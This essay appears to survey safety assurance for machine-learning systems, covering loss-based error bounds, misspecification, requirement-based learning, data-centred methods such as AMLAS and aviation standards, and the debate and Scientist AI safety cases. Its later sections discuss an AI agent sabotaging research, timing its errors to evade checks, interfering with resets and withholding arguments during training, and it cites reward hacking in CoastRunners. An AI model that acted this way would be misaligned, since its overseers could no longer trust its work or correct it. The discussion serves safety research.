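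Pai also proves that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss in use is exactly the probability of failure. The smoother training loss, −log p, also limits the error rate, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. When a yes-or-no network answers wrongly, p is at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.693. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693, and any network with an average loss below 0.086 in use has an error rate below 0.124. Here the loss function does express the safety requirement, and falling short of the ideal loss by a known amount does not undermine the safety argument.

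The difficulty is in knowing the loss in use. EASA asks manufacturers for mathematical bounds on how much worse a network might do in operation than in development, but concedes that for large models such as neural networks these bounds are often too large to help without an unreasonable amount of data. One of them uses the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. With n training examples, and a chance δ that the bound fails,

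gap < √([d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)] / n)

Suppose the runway network answered a yes-or-no question and d equalled its number of weights. With its 179,327 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.25. Even if this very small network had made no errors in training, the bound would allow it to be wrong about a quarter of the time in use. With ten times as many weights and the same images, the bound rises to 0.59, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

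Separate test data give much tighter limits. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to estimate the sign detector's error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger discrepancy. The calculation requires no knowledge of the loss function or how training went, but the samples must be representative of real taxiing.

Misses in successive images are not independent either, since a sign half hidden by snow in one image will probably be half hidden in the next. If the network missed a sign in all 12 images whenever it missed it in one, the component would miss 12.4% of signs, 620 times the limit. Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false and uses it only to set the requirements, which the manufacturer must then verify on realistic sequences. Verifying the limit on missed signs directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 taxi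 operations without a failure. That is feasible here partly because the limit is lenient, since the pilot is the main protection and the safety assessment classes a failed alert as minor.

I think this answers the claim about non-zero errors. Real networks never satisfy their objective exactly, but an engineer can often accept that as long as the loss counts the events that the safety requirement limits.

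### Misspecification

The proviso often fails. Misspecification is a mismatch between the training objective and what the developers want, and it would remain even if all three errors were zero. Maier and colleagues illustrate it with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An AI agent rewarded for passing checkpoints learned to collect rewards by circling endlessly, without finishing the race. More data or a larger network wouldn't have helped, because circling earned a higher score.

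They write G for a function that measures how well a model meets the developer's full intent, and M for the objective that training maximises. They consider a difference between G and M inevitable for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and don't settle unusual cases. People also disagree about what counts as ethical, and experiments show that even one person's choices are often inconsistent. If no coherent G exists, no formula can match it. A bound on the excess risk then guarantees nothing about the developer's aims, because the shortfall measured by G could be arbitrarily large.

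This argument is persuasive for an assistant that has to please millions of people, but it doesn't apply to every network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of proving a precisely stated theorem. If developers reward a model only when a sound proof checker accepts its proof, the objective matches the desired outcome. Pai's sign detector comes close to this, although its requirements don't yet cover false alarms.

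Requiring M to equal G is also stricter than necessary, since doubling every score would change M without changing which model is best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a reward is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently than developers would. This is too lenient for safety. Because training averages the loss across situations, a loss can rank the outputs correctly in every situation and still favour the more dangerous of two models.

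### A rare hazard on an ordinary road

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. The network assigns probabilities to the paths the car could take, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the path the human driver chose. On a wide road, it doesn't matter whether a driver keeps slightly to the left or right, but a model still lowers its average loss by predicting these variations more accurately.

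Compare two models, with numbers chosen for illustration. On ordinary roads, model A has an average loss 0.01 lower than model B's. Once in every 100,000 cases there is a hazard ahead, and the human driver steers around it. Model B gives that manoeuvre a probability close to 1, so its loss there is close to 0. Model A gives it a probability of 0.5, and the other 0.5 to driving into the hazard. Its loss in that case is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693, which adds only

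0.693 / 100,000 ≈ 0.000007

to its average. Model A therefore has the better score by almost the full 0.01. If the car followed these probabilities over ten million cases, it would meet about 100 hazards and hit about 50 of them.

A heavier penalty for confident mistakes would not solve the problem. Model B would have the lower average loss only if the hazard occurred more than about once in 70 cases. At the original frequency, model A would have the higher average loss only if it gave the safe manoeuvre a probability below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

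The example is not quite a pure case of misspecification. The average of −log p is lowest when the model's probabilities match what human drivers actually do, so a model with none of the three errors would avoid the hazard as often as people do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that such failures can persist without estimation or optimisation error, but the cause could still be a network too limited to predict everything well. Their other example doesn't depend on such a limitation, because many drivers roll slowly through stop signs although the law requires a full stop, and a perfect imitator would do the same.

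The hazard case may matter more in practice, because real networks always have some error left. An average loss gives developers no reason to expect this error to fall where it harms people least. Minimising the loss favours leaving the error in rare situations, because they affect the average least.

### Systems that choose their own situations

An error that affects one case in a million may be tolerable in a sign detector, which has no influence over the signs it passes, but it may be intolerable in a system that acts, because such a system can seek out the case it gets wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People would give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both,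 which causes a crash. The agent has learned the first three values correctly but gives the crash a value of 1. It will therefore cause the crash, even though it disagrees with people about only one of the four outcomes.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect and do not value all outcomes equally, an agent can be catastrophic even if it assigns the wrong value to only one outcome. For example, 20 switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, so an agent could agree with its developers about all but one of them and still steer towards the worst. The theorem shows only that such value functions exist and pass a test of average agreement. It does not give the probability that training would produce one, and it assumes the agent has unlimited power to reach the outcome it rates highest.

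Maier and colleagues go further and call harm from over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They rely on theorems whose results depend on how often extreme values occur. If large mismatches between M and G are more common than large real successes, selecting for ever higher scores eventually selects for the mismatch. Calling this harm a default is a judgement, because the theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions and nobody can measure the mismatch when G has no formula.

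One precaution is to optimise less, for example with a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. If it chose among the best 1% of the million settings, it would pick the single bad one about once in 10,500 choices, though its typical choice would be somewhat worse.

### Aligned-PAC learning

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to replace the single loss function with many requirements. Each one has its own loss ℓ, its own distribution D of example situations, and a threshold τ that the average loss must not exceed. They call the approach Aligned-PAC learning, after an established theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. If 𝒯 is the whole population of requirements, the aim is to find a model h that minimises

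P[average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ], for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn at random from 𝒯

which is the probability of failing a randomly chosen requirement.

Separate requirements deal with the rare hazard directly. One might concern imitation on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions to one in a thousand hazardous situations. Model A collides in half of those situations, so it fails the second requirement however much it improves on ordinary roads. The rarity of hazards in traffic no longer matters, because the second requirement's distribution contains only hazards.

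Safety engineers have developed a similar idea for components already in use. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object that many statistical methods assume one failure probability for all conditions. They divide the operating conditions into situations, give each its own guarantee, and update the guarantees as data arrive. They then combine the guarantees according to how often each situation is likely to occur. A network that works by day but fails at night would violate its guarantee for the night, regardless of its average performance.

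A list of requirements also records intent much more fully than a formula like −log p. Before training, other engineers can object that a threshold is too lax or that a situation is missing.

### How much testing the requirements need

Developers can train on only some of the requirements, so they need to know whether success on those extends to the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by squaring the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. An excess of 0.3 scores 0.09, and an average loss at or below the threshold scores 0. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The mis-alignment gap is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average score over the training requirements.

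Their first theorem gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate this gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The evaluators draw N new requirements from the population and test the model on k new examples of each, where

N = 8 × log(4/δ) / ε², rounded up, and k = 1/ε, rounded up

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, log 80 ≈ 4.382, so N = 3,506 and k = 10. The evaluators also make 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, with 10 new examples for each draw, for a total of 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

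Here ε limits only the error in the estimated gap. The share of requirements that the model fails can be far larger than ε. An ε of 0.1 is also coarse because violations are squared. A model could meet every training requirement and miss every new one by 0.3, and the evaluation might still put the gap at zero. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take 350,563 new requirements and about 70 million examples. A more elaborate method in the same paper needs far fewer examples when ε is small, but the paper also proves that the number of new requirements must in general grow in proportion to 1/ε².

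Another of their theorems does limit the share of failures. Suppose a model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of the requirements. If evaluators draw 600 requirements and test 35 examples of each, the chance that the model passes them all is at most 5%. To lower the limit from 1% to one in a thousand, they would need 5,992 requirements, about twice the number of tests Sandia would need for one subsystem at the same confidence. For one in a million, they would need about six million requirements.

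Both theorems hold for any fixed model, however its developers obtained it, so they would also apply to a network trained on a different loss function or bought from a company that kept its methods secret. A well-chosen loss function may have made a good model more likely, but here the only evidence that this model is good comes from the sampled tests.

A further theorem does concern training. It describes a procedure that trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to the requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. The procedure meets all the training requirements, on average over that random choice, if two assumptions hold. The first is that some model can meet practically every requirement with room to spare. The second is that each round of training comes close to the best achievable result. This second assumption is similar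 to the Objective Satisfaction Assumption but weaker, and the paper does not claim that ordinary training always satisfies it. The procedure could also require a lot of training. For 100 requirements, a net margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees that 24,355 rounds are enough, and each round trains a model.

All these results also assume that someone can draw requirements at random from a known population. For a self-driving car, people would have to construct that population, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to do it well. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements would add little, and the probability assigned to each requirement determines how much it counts. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. A hazard that neither people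 nor the generator thought of has zero probability in the population, so a model could pass every test and still fail to avoid it.

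## Training data as a statement of requirements

Another reply to the objection about weights is that developers state their intent through the training data. A list of requirements works only for behaviour that people can put into words. Nobody can define a runway or a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but people can show examples of either. Developers choose which situations to include and label each one, and every label records the answer somebody wanted from the network.

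The safety consultancy Adelard takes this view in a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard reasons that if anyone could give a fixed rule for the right output on every input, programmers could probably implement it without AI. Where no such rule exists, the training data "provides the specification of the AI system".

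### Deciding when an aircraft is on the ground

Rob Ashmore, a fellow of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains how developers can work out which examples they need in the University of York's *The importance of intent*, a short article from 2019. He begins with a requirement for ordinary software: an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it to slow down after landing, should be available only on the ground. Designers might fit a weight-on-wheels switch to each of the two main landing-gear struts and treat the aircraft as on the ground when both switches are on. But the requirement must also hold when a switch is damaged. They could therefore accept a signal from one switch if the wheel on that side is turning fast enough. If W means that a switch is on and R that a wheel is turning, the rule becomes

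on ground = (W₁ and W₂) or (W₁ and R₁) or (W₂ and R₂)

This rule also fails in bad weather. In a crosswind an aircraft may land banked, with weight on only one strut, and on a wet runway a wheel may aquaplane instead of turning. If both happen at once, W₁ is true but W₂, R₁ and R₂ are false, so the reversers stay locked on an aircraft that is already sliding down the runway. Something similar happened in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 touched down on one side first on a wet runway. Its thrust reversers came on several seconds late, and it ran off the end, killing two people.

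Instead of writing a rule, a developer could train a network on sensor readings from thousands of landings, with each reading labeled "on the ground" or "in the air". Ashmore argues that asking what the requirement is for would still help. Each answer identifies a case it must cover, for example a broken switch or heavy rain. He then asks how the training data represent these cases and how the tests address them. He admits this can be difficult because data about some failures are hard or even unethical to collect.

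Without such a list, a dataset can easily lack the cases that matter. Suppose one landing in 10,000 is both banked and wet enough to cause the problem. The chance that 20,000 randomly chosen landings include none of these is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135. A network trained on such a sample could make no mistakes on its data and still learn a rule that fails in banked, wet landings. Developers who have thought about the requirement's purpose can collect or simulate the missing landings, so here their intent does change the data the network learns from.

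### One requirement through the AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure in their 2021 *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Their method is mainly for systems that learn from labeled examples before use and do not keep learning afterwards. Each of its six stages adds a part to the safety argument. One recurring example is a self-driving car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing.

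The first stage starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as hitting someone on the crossing. Engineers work out how a wrong output from the detector could contribute to each hazard. They then require the detector to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away from it. The requirement would be the same if the detector were an ordinary program. If another sensor also looks for pedestrians, engineers may require less of the detector.

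The second stage is to translate the requirement into measurable quantities. The network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that no box should be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. They also suggest a position error of at most 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether a person is present. The detector must perform as required in a defined range of lighting, whatever the person's pose. Experts review these figures, or engineers simulate a car that meets them, to check that they would make the crossing safe.

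The translation can easily lose part of the intent. If "accuracy" means the share of images classified correctly, and only 5% of the images contain a person, a detector that never reports a person is 95% accurate. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one measure and recommend weighing false alarms against missed detections.

The third stage concerns the data. Engineers write requirements of four kinds, which for the pedestrian detector might be as follows:

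- Relevance: the camera that took the images must sit where the car's own camera will, which rules out aerial views.
- Completeness: the images must cover all times of day, with sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting in towns.
- Accuracy: each label must mark the edge of the pedestrian nearest the road. A person is not a point, and the detector may be wrong by only 50 cm.
- Balance: the images must follow a stated distribution across features that matter, such as lighting or the kinds of people shown.

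A dataset can be unbalanced even when it contains equal numbers of each answer. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% from men, although doctors would also use it for women. They also stress label quality. In a study of retinal disease, a model's errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists settled their disagreements together instead of taking a majority vote. The majority-vote labels had recorded their judgement less accurately.

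The team then collects the images and logs its decisions. It prepares one dataset for development, another for the developers' own tests and a third for verification. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to make the network fail. They keep this data from the developers, who could otherwise train the network to handle those particular images without fixing the wider problem. The team must also justify any gaps in the data. For example, JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos, shows people in many poses but only a limited range of crossings. Filming young children running in front of fast cars is also not feasible.

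In the fourth stage, training, developers usually produce several candidate networks, test them on the internal test data and choose the one that best meets the requirements. If they find more mistakes in bright sunlight, they may go back and collect more sunlit images, then train again. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it's much harder to see how to correct a network than how to correct an ordinary program.

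In the fifth stage, testers use the verification data to check the chosen network against each written requirement. Because these data concentrate on difficult conditions, the measured failure rate doesn't estimate the rate on the road. Suppose the network misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 20% in difficult ones. If half the verification images show difficult conditions, it misses 11% of pedestrians in the verification data. If difficult conditions make up 1% of real driving, it misses 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 2.2% on the road. Testers can make this correction only if they know how common difficult conditions are in real driving.

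In the last stage, engineers install the network in the car and test them together, because tests of the network alone can't show, for example, whether the car's computer will produce an answer in time.

The data play a supporting role in the finished safety argument. Engineers argue that the written requirements are a valid translation of the original requirement, and they use the verification results as evidence that the network meets them. Hawkins and colleagues say explicitly that nobody can claim the data alone guarantee this. They claim only that the data are sufficient to make a satisfactory network possible. The same images may also make an unsatisfactory one possible, so even if the claim is true, engineers can't use it to determine which kind they have.

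### Why a training set is not a specification

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification covers every input in its scope, including inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a training set covers only its own examples, which are not guaranteed to be representative.

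The runway network in General Electric's example takes images of 128 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible images, and the developers trained the network on 179,327. Most of the rest would be meaningless speckle that no camera would ever record, but the training data also don't specify the right answer for a new image of a real runway.

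Salay and Czarnecki also object to treating training as a form of verification. Training adjusts the network to match the examples, so its match with them is weak evidence about anything else.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, recommends methods for checking software. The researchers calculated what share of these methods engineers could still use without a specification or a readable implementation, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remained usable, even if engineers could understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remained. Pedestrian detectors usually lack both a full specification and a readable implementation, so at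 most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain.

This objection is strong against the training set but weaker against the developers' intent. Salay and Czarnecki themselves observe that everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. A tester can look at an unfamiliar image and say whether it shows a person. The intent extends well beyond the training set, and developers can draw on it whenever they need a new label. But they can't use it to prove anything about images that nobody has looked at. It also doesn't help much with tasks such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance, where people may not know the right answer.

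### Partial specifications and coverage

Salay and Czarnecki's first remedy is to avoid machine learning where possible. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and write a conventional program for it, using radar or laser sensors. Detecting every obstacle is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, but if it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to identify which of them is a person.

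Where learning is necessary, they ask for two documents: a written specification of the data, and the strongest partial specification of the behaviour that anyone can write. A partial specification is a constraint on the network's function F that must hold for every input I:

if I meets the stated precondition, then I and F(I) together meet the stated postcondition

For instance, a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. Someone in a wheelchair may not fit that description but is still a pedestrian. Anything eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but many shorter things aren't either. Constraints like these cover only the clear cases, so the training examples have to define the others.

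A constraint such as "a pedestrian has two legs and a torso" runs into what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. To check it against an image, engineers need definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which are as hard to write as a definition of "pedestrian". Some constraints avoid this problem because engineers can state them without defining a person. For example, if F classifies an image I, and g moves the image's contents one pixel to the right, engineers can require that F(g(I)) = F(I), so that a person who moves slightly sideways is still classified as a person. They can then use the constraint to generate extra training images, choose a suitable architecture, add a term to the loss function, check the finished network or monitor its outputs on the road.

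A check on the finished network is the most valuable of these for a safety argument because it applies to the network itself. However, a network that ignored its input and always answered "nobody" would also satisfy this constraint. Partial specifications can rule out some bad networks, but identifying a good one still requires examples.

Salay and Czarnecki also require engineers to show that the partial specification and the data requirements together cover the range of possible inputs adequately. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate one way of measuring coverage, with a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They distinguish seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives

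43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

Engineers can count how many of these combinations appear in the data, and may find, for example, no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. The number of combinations grows quickly as they add detail. Including five levels of dirt on the lens and six types of road would raise it to 505,680. Even with full coverage, the network could still get some images of a covered combination wrong, because a combination counts as covered if the data contain a single example of it.

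### Tracing a failure to its source

Even a well-documented dataset may not prevent a failure, and engineers then need to know what to fix. Simon Burton's *A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning* (2022) treats a hazardous output as the end of a causal chain, in which certain inputs expose an insufficiency in the trained model that has causes earlier in development. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. It attributes such insufficiencies to the data, the model's design or the specification of requirements, according to slides by Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements-management tools.

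Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a person in a wheelchair. Perhaps nobody listed wheelchair users among the people it had to detect, which is a fault in the requirements. The team may have listed them but collected too few images or mislabeled them, which is a fault in the data. Or the images may have been adequate, but the network was too small or the developers stopped training too early. In each case the developers intended the car to detect everyone, but the intent was lost at a different point.

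Documents can help distinguish these causes, because engineers can check whether the requirements mention wheelchair users and count how many appear in the data. They usually can't trace the cause further into the network. Adelard considers it infeasible to trace a deficiency in an AI system's inputs to its effect on the outputs. Engineers can add more images and retrain, and if the failure disappears, the data were probably part of the cause. But retraining can change the network's behaviour on all inputs, so they then have to repeat all their tests.

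### Current standards for cars and aircraft

Standards bodies now treat datasets as products that need requirements and checks of their own. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm apply ISO/PAS 8800. The engineers link each safety requirement and each aspect of the car's operating conditions to data requirements. They then derive further requirements from a list of dataset properties, including completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence.

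Developers can easily violate independence by accident. If they split successive frames of one video between the training and test sets, nearly identical images end up in both. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the training and test portions of two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, often cover the same places. When researchers divided the data by location instead, online mapping systems performed significantly worse, because their earlier results had depended partly on training on the same streets.

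European aviation guidance similarly separates checking the data from checking the network. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains the W-shaped version that EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean produced by adding a middle section for learning. Engineers first create datasets from the requirements, then plan the training, train the network and evaluate it on test data. After they install and verify the network on its final hardware, an independent check establishes whether they used the data correctly and whether the data match the requirements.

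These rules are not yet final. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that regulators should ask how applicants selected, labeled and protected their datasets, and whether the datasets are representative. Its formal proposal on trustworthy AI dates from November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. The agency had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (training with rewards).

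The industry's own standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been at work since 2019 and is preparing a document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's slides from that month (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) give a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

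### From curated data to behaviour

A team that follows any of these procedures can show an inspector a good deal of documented intent. The inspector can read why the team wanted night-time images, count them, check a sample of the labels and find out who approved the gaps. In terms of the Overarching Properties, this is mainly evidence for Intent. It gives less support to Correctness, because the dataset influenced the network but isn't part of the finished product. An inspector who examines a weaklink's capacitor, by contrast, is looking at the part that must fail in a fire.

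Adelard's report describes the same weakness. Engineers can derive data requirements from the component's requirements, but they understand too little about how the data and the learning algorithm interact, so Adelard concludes that showing the data requirements to be sufficient will be "challenging, if not impossible".

Good data can make the intended behaviour more likely, but correct labels do not guarantee it. Adelard gives the example of a network meant to detect anomalies in X-ray images. If most of the positive examples come from one hospital and its name appears on the images, the network may learn to recognise the name. Checking the labels would not reveal this, since they could all be medically correct. The training program receives the images and labels but not the reason people collected them, although some researchers have tried including such reasons in language models' training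 text.

Someone who asked what the detector was for would realise that it had to work in other hospitals. The developers could then remove the name, or add healthy patients from the same hospital and sick ones from elsewhere. A network that relied on the name would then make many mistakes in training, so training would push it towards other features. Intent does affect behaviour here, but only for the shortcut that somebody noticed. The hospital may also have used a different X-ray machine or X-rayed its sickest patients lying down, and the developers would have to think of each possibility separately.

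## Safety arguments built on the training process

Better data can remove a shortcut only if somebody has noticed it. A more ambitious reply to the objection about weights relies on the whole training process. If developers could show that only a trustworthy network would score well, and that theirs does, they would have a reason, comparable to a capacitor's melting temperature, to expect good behaviour on inputs nobody has listed.

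This reply is stronger than an appeal to the loss function or the data, which record what developers wanted, because an argument about incentives also explains how training should put that into the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that such arguments can support a safety case but may not complete one. Researchers have since worked out two such arguments in detail.

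### The debate game

The first is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It outlines an argument that a developer might one day make, leaving gaps where the evidence doesn't exist yet. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say it is the first sketch of this kind to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence.

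The imagined system is an AI agent somewhat better than people at AI research. A company runs it in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send in a question, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human work. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data or hiding bugs in code.

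The company can't just reward correct papers, because its staff often can't tell which papers are correct. If they rewarded papers that convinced them, they would train the agent to be convincing. Debate is one proposed solution. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which system is right, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer will lose because the opponent can point out its flaws.

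A judge can't check every step of a long argument, so the debaters narrow it to one small question. Each claim rests on several smaller claims, which rest on smaller ones still, forming a tree. The debaters follow one disputed branch to its end, and the judge settles the claim there. If every claim rests on five others and the tree has ten levels, there are 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at one. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, in which one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, although the players tried only one sequence.

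A dishonest debater can exploit the length of an argument by making an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. In earlier versions of debate, a debater who can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument loses, so a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw. The sketch therefore assumes a newer version called prover-estimator debate. One system, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, gives each claim a probability, so he can express doubt without locating the flaw. It works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer, a condition called stability. When a question is unstable, the procedure returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

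### Four claims about the agent

The safety argument then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain much by changing how it plays.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

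To support the claim about equilibrium, developers would need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach one. They would also watch for rewards to level off during training, and would have to show that training didn't get stuck at a poor strategy, where rewards can level off too. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence here. Computers can quickly solve a simpler class of games, but that class doesn't include debate.

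The claim about errors is hard to establish because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues address this with a hypothetical procedure, M, which writes out the whole tree of arguments and consults a judge at the end of every branch. M would take far too many resources to run. Developers would prove that debaters at equilibrium give nearly the same answers as M, and then argue separately that M's answers are mostly true.

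That second argument depends on human judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but their shared biases would not. A model that simulates human judges would also do most of the judging, and it might simulate them inaccurately. Even perfect judges who see only the end of each branch wouldn't notice if a debater used a word in one sense in one branch and in another sense in the next.

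Continued training is meant to prevent drift. The company puts every action to a debate and updates the agent after every k actions, using the same rewards as before. An agent that began to behave worse in use would therefore lose reward for it. Buhl and colleagues express the total harm over T decisions, leaving out constant factors, as

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do. Take k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001. The first term averages 0.1ρ per decision over 10,000 decisions, and only 0.01ρ over a million. The second term stays at 0.001ρ per decision however long the agent runs. Continued training wears away the mistakes that debate can detect, but the mistakes that debate misses remain.

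The claim about harm is mostly about the setting. Buhl and colleagues suppose that the agent uses every leftover error to do as much damage as it can. They argue that successful sabotage would still take some number Z of bad actions, more than the agent could manage before the next reset. A copy of the agent trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

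### How a capable agent could place its errors

A low error rate gives less protection than it seems to if the agent can choose when to make its errors. Suppose that a run consists of n = 1,000 actions, that ε is 0.001 and that sabotage takes Z = 10 bad actions. The agent makes one error per run on average. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in the same run would be about one in nine million. But an agent could make ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others. Its error rate would be the same, and it would succeed once in ten runs. In general, the error rate alone guarantees only that

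P(at least Z errors in a run) ≤ nε / Z

To bring this limit down to one in a million, the company would need an error rate of one in a hundred million.

The repeated checks on the paper have a similar weakness, because their errors may not be independent. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing six. But a paper that exploited a bias shared by all the judges would be as likely to pass six debates as one. Sandia's engineers have the same concern about a flood that disables two safety components at once.

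Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre between runs because a capable agent might coordinate its errors. They concede that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate copies might also coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system.

Buhl and colleagues regard exploration as another major gap. Training can only reinforce what a model tries. A model trying to avoid a change in its behaviour could withhold certain good arguments, and its rewards would then level off just as they would at equilibrium. This is called exploration hacking. One test would be to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she had not been withholding arguments. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas of this sort but say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee.

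The missing guarantee is at least well defined. Developers would have to show that the model wasn't passing up much higher rewards, which doesn't require defining or finding a hidden goal. However, the guarantee is of little use if the judges reward wrong answers, because a model that explores thoroughly will then find the wrong answers they reward most.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but it has not done so when both knew much the same things. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They also limit it to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, because retraining would come too late if a single bad action were catastrophic.

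### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In debate, the developers allow for an agent with bad goals and try to make honesty the winning strategy. Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers instead want to stop such goals from forming. Their main worry in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They trace it to two features of current training. Language models learn to imitate human text, which is full of human aims, and developers then reward the models' answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

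The proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a chosen prior and a fixed dataset. The training objective is zero only when the match is exact.

A program must first mark every record in the dataset as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can go in as a fact. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards goes in only as something the society claimed. The Predictor then has to infer whether the claim is true from how well its truth would explain the rest of the data. This is meant to keep the Predictor from adopting the writers' goals or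 giving users the answers they want to hear.

A guardrail written in ordinary code decides whether to release each answer, using the Predictor's own estimates of harm. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p / (1 − p)), if the system releases the answer and if it does not. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. The system withholds an answer if the rise reaches a set threshold.

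### Consequence-invariance

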